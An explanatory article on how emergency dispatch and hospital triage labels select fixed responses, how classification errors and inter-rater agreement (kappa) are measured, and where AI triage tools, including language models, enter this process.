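# When an AI's classification selects a fixed response: measuring, limiting and escalating its errors

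## How a classification comes to select a fixed response

Emergency services usually put each case into a category and then give the response that a committee chose for that category long before the case arose. Ambulance dispatch centres and hospital emergency departments have worked this way for decades, and police and computer security teams have their own versions. The category is the *label*, and whoever or whatever assigns it (a nurse, a scripted questionnaire, an AI model) is the *classifier*. The response for a label is a *protocol*, and the list that pairs labels with protocols is the *response table*.

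Suppose a woman rings 911, the North American emergency number, because her brother has fallen to the kitchen floor and is jerking all over. Her local centre uses the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a script of questions and codes that the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch maintains. The dispatcher asks some opening questions, learns that the problem is a seizure and turns to card 12, one of several dozen numbered cards, each for one kind of complaint. (MPDS's own name for a card is "protocol". Here that word always means the response.)

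Dispatchers use card 12 to distinguish an ordinary seizure from something worse. IAED Journal's *Seize The Moment*, a training article for dispatchers, explains that a full-body seizure usually ends within a minute or two, so a patient who is still convulsing when the dispatcher finishes the questions may have a more serious underlying condition. Cardiac arrest can also look like a seizure to a bystander, so the dispatcher wants to know whether the patient breathes properly and wakes up once the jerking stops. In this call the jerking has not stopped, so the dispatcher picks the line "continuous or multiple seizures" and gets the code 12-D-2 (card 12, level D, line 2).

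To send an ambulance, the dispatcher needs the response table. *Determinant Codes Versus Response* (Clawson and Dernocoeur, 2001) gives a worked example for level D of the seizure card, in which the local committees choose an advanced life support ambulance with lights and siren, entered as "ALS Amb HOT". An advanced crew can provide treatment that a basic crew cannot, such as intravenous drugs. The alternative to HOT is COLD, which means ordinary driving. Once the entry is in the table, the code determines what is sent, so nobody has to work it out during the call, though the dispatcher may send more than the table lists.

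### Who owns the code and who owns the response

Clawson and Dernocoeur stress that the codes have "no response value as such". A body within the academy maintains the codes, and a local agency may not move or reword one, but it can propose a change. Each agency chooses its own responses, subject to its medical director's approval. Clawson and Dernocoeur compare the codes to the diagnosis groups that American hospitals use for billing, which are the same at every hospital even though each hospital charges its own prices.

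The response assigned to a code varies between services, and different codes can bring the same response. In Clawson and Dernocoeur's example of a busy volunteer service, a level D code brings two crews, the on-call emergency medical technicians and a backup, both with lights and siren. ICEMA's *Medical Priority Dispatch Minimum Response Assignments for Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Categories* (2025), which covers the area around San Bernardino, California, assigns an advanced crew to every seizure code, including 12-D-2 and the lowest, 12-A-1, which is for a patient who has stopped seizing and is breathing. A dispatcher there who mixed up those two codes would send the same type of crew. A similar mistake on the abdominal pain card would change the crew, because a patient who is not alert gets an advanced crew and plain abdominal pain gets a basic one. Some codes bring no ambulance.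 Poisoning without symptoms goes to poison control, and certain psychiatric codes go to the police alone.

The system had 296 codes in 2001. *Does The MPDS Over-Triage?* (Scott and Clawson, 2026) puts the number at about 900, or nearly 3,300 with suffixes, the extra letters that distinguish, for example, a stabbing from a shooting so that responders know how far back to stay. There are far fewer responses, and the average agency in 2001 seemed to use about three. Many labelling errors therefore cannot change the type of response, because the right and wrong labels lead to the same entry in the table.

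The six levels are named Echo, Delta, Charlie, Bravo, Alpha and Omega. According to Clawson and Dernocoeur, the letters stand for a position on a grid, with speed on one axis and the crew's skill on the other, although a newcomer will naturally read them as a ranking from worst to mildest. Alpha might mean a basic crew driving normally, and Delta an advanced crew with the siren on. Scott and Clawson give an example of Charlie: a patient aged 35 or older who has chest pain but is breathing normally and has no other cardiac symptom. The generic response is a single advanced ambulance without the siren. That patient needs skill more than speed. Bravo means a basic crew in a hurry, so there is no general answer to whether it is "worse" than Charlie.

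Scott and Clawson say that higher-priority codes do go with sicker patients in the aggregate. But a code does not reliably show how sick an individual patient is. Nor does a code's letter determine the response. In South Carolina, Greenville County EMS's *Standard Response Matrix for First Responders* pairs the code 3-B-2, serious bleeding from an animal bite, with a response named "Charlie". Clawson and Dernocoeur had advised agencies to name their responses X-ray, Yankee or Zulu to avoid this confusion.

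### Hospital triage, where the label settles less

If the brother reaches a hospital, a nurse will classify him again. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) describes the scale that 94% of US emergency departments use. The scale has five levels, with 1 the most urgent, and the nurse chooses a level by working through up to four decision points in order.

- **A.** Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the level is 1. An active seizure qualifies, and so does a blocked airway.
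- **B.** Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2. A pain score of 7 out of 10 makes the nurse consider level 2 without settling it: a patient with a simple fracture can wait with ice and painkillers, and one in a sickle cell crisis should not.
- **C.** How many kinds of resource will staff use before they can discharge, admit or transfer the patient? None gives level 5, one gives level 4, two or more give level 3. The nurse counts kinds and ignores the number of tests, so a blood count plus a urine test is one resource, while a blood count plus a chest X-ray is two. A physical examination, tablets and a prescription count for nothing.
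- **D.** Are the vital signs out of range? For an adult the thresholds are a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or oxygen saturation below 92%. A reading past the threshold sends the nurse back to reconsider, possibly up to level 2.

Step D requires the nurse to use judgement. In one of the handbook's cases, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3. In another, a 72-year-old with chronic lung disease has an infected cat bite. Her lung disease could easily explain her readings, but the nurse should still move her up to level 2 because her steroids may be hiding her body's reaction to sepsis.

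The brother could get almost any level, depending on when the nurse sees him. He is a level 1 if he is still convulsing at the door and a level 2 if he is drowsy and confused afterwards. If he is fully alert again and has a known history of seizures, the nurse goes on to consider his physical state and count resources.

The level then mostly determines his place in the queue. It also gives staff a shorthand (a charge nurse who hears "level 1" knows the patient is unstable), and some departments use it to send patients to treatment areas outside the main one. It does not determine the treatment. Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, it also does not set a maximum wait for a doctor. The levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no measured distance between them, so an average level of 2.7 for a department is meaningless.

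### Why keep the label apart from the response

Assigning a fixed response to each code is faster than leaving the choice to the dispatcher, because the agency settles questions about vehicles, geography and local politics before the system goes live. It also makes dispatching more consistent, since the same answers should produce the same code whoever is on shift. A reviewer can then audit a call by replaying the recording and checking whether the answers lead to the code.

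Common codes also let cities and countries compare their caseloads even when they own quite different ambulances. And there is the lawyer's reason. Clawson and Dernocoeur tell agencies to document why they depart from their usual response for any code, since the document becomes the agency's own standard of practice. (Presumably a plaintiff can use that standard too.)

The hospital evidence suggests another reason, perhaps the best one. According to the Emergency Nurses Association, nurses in crowded departments have tended to assign levels by how many beds were free, and colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade a patient because the department is full. The current edition removed wording that had encouraged this. Once capacity affects the label, the records no longer show how sick the patients were, so nobody can tell from them whether a department had mild cases or no free beds.

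The label is never entirely separate from local practice. According to a footnote to the handbook's own examples, a 19-year-old with a sore throat is a level 4 where the department takes throat cultures and a level 5 where it doesn't. This is despite the handbook's position that a patient should need the same general resources in any emergency department.

It also divides responsibility for errors. Scott and Clawson write that the local agency "entirely" determines the allocation of resources, and that the academy never does. Clawson devised MPDS and the academy published the article, so both have an interest in blaming others for oversized responses. But the article is right about who fills in the table. Anyone investigating why the wrong ambulance was sent has to check whether the code was wrong and, if it was right, whether the table entry was poor.

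### Where an AI can enter

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. This figure doesn't separate centres that use AI from those still testing or considering it. It is also weak evidence about triage in particular, because the 740 professionals surveyed thought AI should start with routine jobs such as transcription and translation. AI can affect the label at three points.

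An AI can replace the person who questions callers. In July 2025, Seoul began piloting a voice system for its 119 emergency line, which used to put callers on hold when too many rang at once. The Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting* reports that the system can take up to 240 waiting calls at the same time. According to Smart City Korea's *AI가 119 신고 받아 골든타임 확보한다* (2025), it asks callers what has happened and where, and passes urgent calls to human staff first. People still handle those emergencies, but the system's label determines which callers reach them soonest.

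An AI system can propose a label and leave the decision to a human. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that software from the Danish company Corti listens to all of Seattle's 911 medical calls. Since December 2023, it has shown dispatchers a message when a call looks suitable for a nurse line in Texas instead of an immediate ambulance. Dispatchers may ignore the message without penalty, and the fire department stresses that they have the final say. The nurse line is exempt from the city's usual ambulance response standards, and callers sent there may wait hours. The department told Beekman it had no metrics to share on whether the AI improves outcomes. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that a 2019 memo had warned of bias by accent, disability and race, that the warning went unaddressed, and that experts now want the system suspended until the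 city completes a public evaluation.

The software can also trigger the response without a person in between. NTIA's *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a US government guide, describes call diversion for storms, when people ring about fallen trees. The system sends non-urgent calls to another department "without requiring manual intervention". CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency, mentions automated notifications to responders when certain keywords appear in a live transcript. These uses are modest, but a storm call that the system wrongly classifies as non-urgent leaves the emergency queue before any dispatcher has heard it.

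A language model could fill any of these roles. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave eleven language models a police call transcript and five priority levels, and told them to reply with one level and nothing else. Such an answer could go straight into a response table. Several of the levels describe a response (Delta is "Officers are needed immediately"), so a model that picks one is judging both the case and the proper response in a single step, which MPDS tries to avoid.

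### Counting the errors

Take an invented agency with three codes for seizures. Its response table gives D an advanced crew with the siren on, C an advanced crew without the siren, and A a basic crew without the siren. A classifier labels thirty calls. A panel of experts then reviews the recordings and decides what each label should have been. The panel is the *reference standard*, the thing taken as correct when someone counts errors. The care a patient later received, or the outcome, could serve instead. Setting the two sets of labels against each other gives a *confusion matrix*:

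| Panel's label | Classifier said D | Classifier said C | Classifier said A |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The diagonal holds the 21 calls on which classifier and panel agree. The three calls to its right are *under-triage*: the patient got a less urgent label than the panel thought right. The six to its left are *over-triage*, the opposite mistake. Even within under-triage the errors differ. One of the two mislabelled D patients gets the right crew without the siren, and the other gets a basic crew without the siren. Under San Bernardino's table all nine errors would still be in the matrix, and all nine patients would get an advanced crew regardless. (Add a Bravo code and the counting itself gets harder, since a Charlie patient labelled Bravo gets a faster crew with less skill. Is that over or under?)

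The counts also depend on the reference standard. If one of the six patients in the top left corner stops convulsing and is fully alert by the time the ambulance arrives, the panel, listening to the call, would still say D. A reviewer who goes by what the crew found would say A, and over-triage would rise from six to seven although the classifier's output is unchanged. Scott and Clawson object to counting this way because a code records a risk at the moment of the call, not a diagnosis. By contrast, NEMSIS, the US information system for ambulance records, excludes the dispatch reason "seizure" from its definition of a seizure case because it may not match what the crew found on the scene.

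## Agreement between raters, and why it is not accuracy

Having an expert panel replay every recording is slow and expensive, so many evaluations have no reference standard. Instead, researchers give the same cases to two raters and count how often their labels match. They can do this without knowing the right labels, which makes agreement quick and cheap to measure but also a poor guide to errors.

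### Cohen's kappa, with and without credit for near misses

Suppose two nurses triage the same 100 patients, and every patient gets a 2, a 3 or a 4 on a five-level hospital scale.

| First nurse | Second nurse: 2 | Second nurse: 3 | Second nurse: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 patients. Some of those matches would turn up even if both nurses handed out levels blindly in their usual proportions. Each of them gives level 2 to 20% of patients, so by luck alone both would give it to the same patient 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The same sum gives 25% for level 3 and 9% for level 4, which makes 38% in all. Cohen's *kappa* (κ) measures how far the nurses got from that 38% towards full agreement:

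κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.60 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

All 40 disagreements in the table are by a single level, and plain kappa treats each of them as a complete miss. *Weighted* kappa gives part credit. Every pair of labels carries a penalty, from 0 for a match to 1 for the widest possible gap:

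weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the gap divided by the widest gap. Quadratic weights square that fraction. Over the three levels in use here, the penalty for a one-level gap is 0.5 with linear weights and 0.25 with quadratic weights. Within each weighting, counting all five levels would shrink every penalty by the same factor, so kappa would not change. By chance, the nurses would be one level apart on 50% of patients and two levels apart on 12%.

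- **Linear:** the observed penalty is 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, the chance penalty is 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.37, and kappa is 0.46.
- **Quadratic:** the observed penalty is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, the chance penalty is 0.125 + 0.12 = 0.245, and kappa is 0.59.

So the same two nurses score 0.35, 0.46 or 0.59, depending on the formula.

Kappa also isn't comparable with a percentage. It can never exceed the raw agreement it is calculated from, so we should expect it to be the lower figure. *A review of triage accuracy and future direction* describes 79 Swedish nurses who triaged written cases with 73% accuracy and an unweighted kappa of 0.61, and takes the lower kappa as a sign that the nurses understood the system differently. Perhaps they did, but we should expect a kappa below the percentage anyway.

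### How well nurses agree

In 2005 Göransson and colleagues gave 18 written patient scenarios to 423 Swedish nurses, who rated them on the five-level Canadian scale. The nurses chose the expected level 57.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46 unweighted and 0.71 weighted. The systematic review *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* (Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues, 2011) reports the study's agreement by level as 85.4% for level 1 and 65.1% for level 5, but only 32% to 40% for the three levels between. Most nurses recognised the patients in immediate danger of death, but their ratings varied widely across the middle levels, where an emergency department does much of its sorting.

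Accuracy also varied widely around the average. According to *Emergency department triage* (2006), which covers the same 423 nurses, the weakest nurse got 4 of the 18 scenarios right (22%) and the strongest got 16 (89%). None of the personal characteristics in the study was related to a nurse's accuracy.

Farrohknia and colleagues list five studies of the Canadian scale, with kappas from 0.20 to 0.80. The two highest (0.80 and 0.77) are weighted and come from written scenarios. The two lowest (0.20 and 0.40) are unweighted and come from real patients, in studies that used a computerised version of the scale. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from the weighting and how much from the patients. For an American study of more than 5,000 patients, they list a kappa of 0.45 as "unknown type". Of the ten reliability studies they included, they rated nine as low quality, mainly because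 the choice of patients and nurses was unsuitable or poorly described.

Written scenarios may overstate agreement because both raters read the same facts, whereas a live patient can tell the second nurse something the first never heard. Van Veen, Teunen-van Der Walle and colleagues (2010) tried both methods in *Repeatability of the Manchester triage system for children*. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.83 on written scenarios and 0.65 on 198 children whom nurses triaged simultaneously in the department. *Interobserver agreement in emergency department triage* describes a harder test, in which two certified nurses interviewed the same patient separately. They agreed on 53% of patients, with a kappa of 0.30. Agreement was no better when they knew the vital signs (49%, kappa 0.25). The scale they used was designed for use over the telephone, which may explain some of the poor agreement.

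Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, pooled 13 studies of children's triage and found a smaller difference between live patients (0.71) and written cases (0.74). Their results by scale vary much more:

| Scale | Pooled weighted kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Australasian | 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Canadian | 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.72 |
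| Manchester | 0.76 | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| Emergency Severity Index | 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.88 |

It would be easy to read this as a league table, and Ebrahimi and colleagues do conclude that the Emergency Severity Index is the most reliable of the four. The evidence is thin for that. The Manchester row rests on a single Dutch study with two subgroups, and the Canadian row on three studies, all from Canada. Two later studies did much to lift the figure for the Emergency Severity Index, which had stood at 0.67 without them. (The paper's discussion section also gives slightly different numbers from its results, such as 0.31 for the Australasian scale.)

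Ebrahimi and colleagues prefer unweighted kappa for triage because an error of one level may be enough to endanger a critically ill patient, and weighting makes such an error look minor.

### Charging more for the dangerous mistakes

Two Dutch researchers had already tried to fix the weights instead of dropping them. Van der Wulp's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Reliability and validity of emergency department triage systems*, starts from the finding that the Manchester system's consistency was "substantial" even though nurses had mistriaged a substantial percentage of the cases. Van der Wulp reviewed the usual weighting schemes and concluded that they gave too much credit for mistriage. The alternative, *triage-weighted kappa*, adjusts the penalties for how serious the mistriage is. With this measure, reported reliability fell "substantially" in the thesis. Van der Wulp and van Stel (2009) reported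 the same finding in a journal article, *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*. Twomey, Wallis and colleagues (2010) discussed the measure in a letter to the journal, *Triage-weighted kappa: a more appropriate triage reliability measure*, and the journal printed a reply from van der Wulp and van Stel.

Changing the penalties can lower kappa even when the labels in the table of 100 patients stay the same. Linear and quadratic weights penalise labelling a level 2 patient as 3 the same as labelling a level 3 patient as 2, although the first mistake may leave someone with sepsis in the waiting room and the second uses up a bed. Suppose the first nurse is an expert whose levels count as correct. Any under-triage gets the full penalty of 1, as does over-triage by two levels, while over-triage by one level gets 0.5. (These penalties are invented for the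 example and are not van der Wulp and van Stel's.) The observed penalty is then 0.30, the penalty expected by chance is 0.495, and kappa is 0.39, down from 0.59 with quadratic weights.

Penalties of this kind require someone to decide which rater was right, because otherwise no one can tell which disagreements are under-triage. A researcher who has already decided that has a reference standard and could count the under-triaged patients, which would be easier to interpret than any kappa.

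### The same raters on a different mix of patients

Kappa also depends on the proportion of patients who are urgent. Suppose two nurses only have to say whether a patient is urgent, each is right 90% of the time on both urgent and non-urgent patients, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82% of patients (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%), whatever the proportion of urgent cases. In a department where half the patients are urgent, chance agreement is 50% and their kappa is 0.64. If only a tenth are urgent, both nurses say "not urgent" most of the time, so chance agreement rises to about 70% and kappa falls to 0.39.

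An evaluator could therefore unintentionally make a classifier look more or less reliable by choosing where to test it. Van der Wulp's answer is to plot each kappa against the minimum, "normal" and maximum values it could take, which shows how skewed the data are, and to compare triage systems only after correcting them equally for chance. The children's figures above have not been corrected this way, and the four scales were used on different children in different countries.

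Weights and case mix together can make agreement figures confusing, as a dispute over a Saudi study shows. Alquraini, Awad and Hijazi (2015), in *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) in Saudi Arabia*, had ten nurses triage 160 cases on paper and reported a kappa of 0.871. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al.*, pointed out that raw agreement was only 52% to 61% at each level.

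Two nurses can agree on 56% of patients and still have a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.89. This happens if they are one level apart on the other 44% and the patients are spread evenly over five levels.

Mirhaghi is right, then, that weighting can hide many one-level disagreements. But having few patients at the extremes seems to lower kappa, not raise it as Mirhaghi argues on the grounds that extreme disagreements then seldom occur. If the same two nurses see patients only at levels 2, 3 and 4, still evenly spread and with 44% of ratings one level apart, their kappa falls to 0.67. This is because chance also produces fewer wide gaps, so the one-level disagreements count for more by comparison.

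### From "the raters agree" to "the label is safe to act on"

Ebrahimi and colleagues call the pooled agreement acceptable for triage in children's emergency departments, and they also warn that reliability is different from validity, meaning whether the label is right. Skipping the warning is easy. The inference from agreement to safe action needs four premises:

1. The raters gave the test cases the same labels.
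2. They did so because they recognised how urgent each case was.
3. They would do as well on the cases that arrive once the label is in use.
4. The response table gives a correctly labelled case a suitable response.

A high kappa is evidence only that the labels matched or, if the kappa is weighted, that they were close. Kappa does not assess the response table, in which a hospital or dispatch agency can pair a good label with a poor response. Performance on future cases depends on whether they resemble the test cases.

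Inferring accuracy from agreement usually depends most weakly on the assumption about why the raters agreed. Two raters can choose the same label because both recognised a heart attack, or because both follow the same crude rule, lack the same information, or choose level 3 when in doubt. *Challenges in the validation of triage systems at emergency departments* therefore argues for shifting evaluation from consensus towards testing a system's decision rules against a reference standard.

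*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of agreement without accuracy. The paper introduces an evaluation framework, SAFE-Triage, and applies it to two tools that question patients and then assign a level on the Emergency Severity Index. In the first, called prompted triage, the language model GPT-5.2 (an OpenAI model since superseded) both questions the patient and assigns the level, following written instructions. In the second, called rule-augmented triage, a language model writes only the text, and a statistical model sets the level. The statistical model makes an estimate from the patient's age, sex, history of hypertension and diabetes, and type of complaint, adjusts it using a set of yes-or-no symptoms, and rounds it to the nearest level.

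To measure consistency, the researchers ran 40 patient cases through each tool 20 times and calculated the share of runs that gave the most common level. To measure accuracy, they used 10,030 other visits from a US hospital database and compared each tool's level with the one the triage nurse had recorded.

| | Prompted | Rule-augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency over 20 runs | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Same level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
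| Under-triage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Over-triage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 patients given a less urgent level | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Level 1 patients put at level 3 or lower | 1.9% | 45.1% |

The rule-augmented tool gave the same triage level every time but under-triaged more than twice as often. Its perfect consistency score was guaranteed, because the formula has no random element and gives the same result on all 20 runs. The patient's answers in the simulated interview could not change the level either, since the tool calculated it from the case record.

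Consistency does limit accuracy. If a tool gives its most common level in 17 runs out of 20, an average run can't be right more than 85% of the time on those cases. The prompted tool's average accuracy on the 40 cases therefore couldn't exceed 85%, while the rule-augmented tool's could reach 100%. But high consistency doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because a tool that labelled every patient level 3 would also score 1.00 for consistency.

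The comparison has weaknesses that could bias it in different directions, but none of them justifies inferring accuracy from consistency. The nurses had measured vital signs and looked at the patients, which neither tool could do, so a mismatch is not always the tool's mistake. Every patient in the sample was later admitted to hospital, and only 43 of the 10,030 had a level of 4 or 5, so the percentages would probably be different in an ordinary waiting room. The statistical model's input also treated any symptom missing from the record as absent. On the other hand, the researchers had fitted that model to the same 10,030 visits, which should have helped it. It matched the nurse only 39.6% of the time on visits held back from the fitting. Because the researchers measured consistency and accuracy on different cases, with slightly different versions of the statistical model, we can't tell from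 the table whether the prompted tool was wrong on the same patients it classified inconsistently.

### When the raters are copies of one model

Agreement is informative when the raters could easily have disagreed. If two raters each answer an urgent-or-not question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of cases and both are wrong on 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of cases, and they are right in 94% of those.

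Two identical copies of a model that always gives the same answer to the same case agree on every case. If the model is right on 80% of cases, the copies' shared answer is also right on only 80%. Real pairs of raters fall somewhere between duplication and independence. If two raters, each right on 80% of cases, duplicate each other on half the cases and err independently on the rest, they agree on 84% of cases and are right on 86% of those.

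| Mistakes | Cases on which they agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 94% |
| Duplicated on half the cases | 84% | 86% |
| Identical | 100% | 80% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, agreement rises but becomes weaker evidence of accuracy. Someone who chose the pair of raters with the highest kappa would therefore choose the copies.

A language model's answers can vary from run to run, but two of Heerschap and colleagues' cases suggest that it can still repeat the same label as consistently as a formula. One was a man in his sixties with worsening back pain, leg weakness and bowel incontinence, whom the nurse had put at level 1. Both warning symptoms came up in all 20 runs, and each time the prompted tool listed a serious spinal cause but gave level 2. The other was a woman in her twenties with fever, headache and a stiff neck, whom the nurse had also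 put at level 1. The tool named meningitis in every run but still gave level 2. A hospital that ran the model 20 times and took a majority vote would have had unanimous support for a less urgent level than the nurse's.

It is less certain that level 2 was wrong. The scale reserves level 1 for patients who need an immediate lifesaving intervention, and an expert might well agree with the model in both cases. The rule-augmented tool's level 3 is much harder to defend. Either way, the twentieth run gave the hospital no information about the level that the first had not. Two cases can't establish how often a model repeats its mistakes, only that unanimous runs can differ from the reference label.

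People share errors too. Nurses who took the same course may have learned the same bad habit. Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect something similar behind the highest agreement between raters in their data, 0.84 between physicians and experts, because the experts who run such studies tend to pick physicians much like themselves. But people bring different experience to a case. Individual accuracy among the 423 Swedish nurses ranged from 22% to 89%, so they can't all have made the same mistakes. For a service that plans to use a second reading as a safeguard, agreement between two nurses working separately is better evidence that a classification is correct than agreement between two runs of one model with the same average accuracy.

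Using a different company's model as the judge may be only a partial remedy. Heerschap and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to do the prompted triage, to act as the patient for that tool, and to score both tools' output. They checked the scoring by repeating it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two judges favoured the same tool on 11 of 12 qualities, and the clinicians who scored the tools also preferred the prompted one overall. Case by case, though, both judges' scores were only weakly related to the clinicians', with average correlations of about 0.2. A narrow range of scores may again be part of the reason, since the clinicians gave the prompted tool an average of 5.75 out of 6. But they gave the rule-augmented tool an average of 4.63, and the correlations there were hardly better.

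## What counts as under-triage and over-triage

The same label can be judged differently depending on which of the three usual reference standards is used: an expert panel's label, the care the patient later received, or the eventual outcome.

### The patient who was alert again when the crew arrived

Suppose a man has hit his head, and the caller says he is awake but not responding normally. The dispatcher records "not alert", which leads to the code 30-D-3 and a fast response in case the injury is severe. When the crew arrives, he is fully alert. This is not over-triage under Scott and Clawson's argument that a code records risk at the moment of the call.

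The crew's notes would look the same in at least three situations. The man may have been confused and recovered, the caller may have mistaken fright for confusion, or the dispatcher may have misheard the answer. Only the last is the dispatcher's mistake, and an expert could catch it by replaying the recording. The expert couldn't tell the first two apart, because the recording contains only the caller's description.

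So if the dispatcher heard correctly, the label was right about the man's risk, even though he didn't need the siren. But that defence alone would excuse any urgent label. A claim about risk has to be tested on many patients, and those with an urgent code should need urgent care far more often than those with a milder one. How often they must need it to justify a siren depends on the harm done by sending one unnecessarily and by responding too slowly.

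### Where each reference standard goes wrong

An expert panel can judge the correct level from the same information as the classifier. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a plan for a study at seven centres, has experts with at least five years of triage experience watch nurses triage patients and record the level they consider correct. This method fails when a patient's dangerous illness doesn't show yet, because the nurse and the expert can both choose level 4 and the panel then records the label as correct, even though the patient needed a doctor at once. *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems*, a review, adds that using clinicians' opinions as the standard favours clinicians over software.

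The care a patient received is easier to extract from records, but it depends on the doctor as well as the patient. A nurse's level 3 counts as right if a cautious doctor orders a blood test and a scan, but as over-triage if the same patient sees a colleague who sends them home after an examination.

Later outcomes such as death, though seemingly more objective, can make a correct triage level look wrong. A man with terminal cancer may come in with a minor complaint, correctly get a low urgency level, and die in hospital a week later. A woman with a severe allergic reaction may get prompt treatment and go home well, which makes her urgent label look excessive. *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) discusses a comparison of three triage systems in which 12.4%, 6.3% and 0.8% of patients in the least urgent category died in hospital. Those differences may reflect missed emergencies,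 or different proportions of patients whose deaths triage could not have prevented.

Researchers have not settled on one standard for urgency. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, a systematic review, found 47 studies that used hospital admission, 14 that used resources, 13 that used intensive care, 12 that used death in the emergency department and 9 that used expert opinion. Many studies used several of these. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* describes an attempt to combine such items into a three-category standard for almost 300,000 visits, because no item alone separates urgent from non-urgent patients well, but the combined standard is still only a proxy for urgency.

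### Five million visits judged by the care that followed

The largest study of the Emergency Severity Index, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), uses the care standard. It covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency doctors and three nurses first ranked the treatments in the hospitals' records by how critical they were. In the table below, "immediate lifesaving care" means, for example, a ventilator or admission to intensive care within an hour of arrival. "Critical care" also includes the same treatment given later and a second list of critical drugs.

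| Nurse's level | Under-triage if the patient had | Over-triage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | Fewer than two kinds of resource and no critical care |
| 2 | Immediate lifesaving care | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | Any critical care | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | More than one kind of resource, any listed treatment, or admission | No resources |
| 5 | Any resource, any listed treatment, or admission | (not possible) |

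Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9% by these rules. The 3.3% is low partly because few adults needed critical care. Nurses gave level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who had critical care. This figure is the *sensitivity*, the share of urgent cases that get an urgent label. In the smaller group who had immediate lifesaving care, nurses gave 60.9% a less urgent level than 1. Most of those were at level 2, next in line for a doctor, but 14.1% of the group were at level 3 or less urgent.

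The eight clinicians also checked 200 records without seeing the computed verdicts, and their judgments matched 96% of those verdicts. That is good evidence that the rules match how these clinicians think. It also means the care standard partly depends on an expert panel.

Levels 2 and 3 have the same test for over-triage, but level 2 has a more lenient test for under-triage, so a nurse who moved every level 3 patient up to level 2 could only improve her score, even though the waiting room would no longer have any useful order. Nearly four in five visits were at one of these two levels. The rules also count a patient with a sudden, severe headache as over-triaged if they get one scan and go home, even though the handbook puts high-risk patients at level 2 regardless of the resources they need.

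Some patients may also count as under-triaged because they got worse after triage. Of 24,181 level 3 patients who counted as under-triaged because of a second-list drug, about half had received concentrated glucose, and more than half of those were on insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. Some of them could have been stable on arrival and developed low blood sugar during a long wait. Sax and colleagues regard only about a third of the under-triage as "meaningful", which excludes, for example, level 4 patients who used one more resource than expected.

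### Why the figures for children are so much higher

The same group repeated the exercise for children in *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024). They counted 7.4% of 1,016,816 visits as under-triage and 58.5% as over-triage, so nurses triaged only 34.1% correctly.

Nurses may not be wrong about two children in three, because the researchers didn't count specialist consultations or simple procedures, which the hospital records did not consistently show. For example, a child with a cut who needs only stitches requires one resource, which is level 4 in the handbook. Because the study didn't count the stitches, it would classify a nurse's choice of level 4 as over-triage. MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage* reports a warning from the accompanying editorial that this omission may inflate over-triage. The SGEM's *Are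 ESI Levels Accurate for Triage of Pediatric Patients* (2025) notes that it could also hide some under-triage. The SGEM also objects that the total treats a level 4 child who should have been a 5 the same as one who should have been a 1.

Kaiser Permanente's *Current emergency room methods often overtriage children* describes a later analysis of more than a million children's visits to the same hospitals in the same years. Over-triage was again 58.5%, but under-triage was 4.3%, compared with 7.4% in the earlier analysis. The nurses' labels had not changed, so presumably the researchers had changed what they counted.

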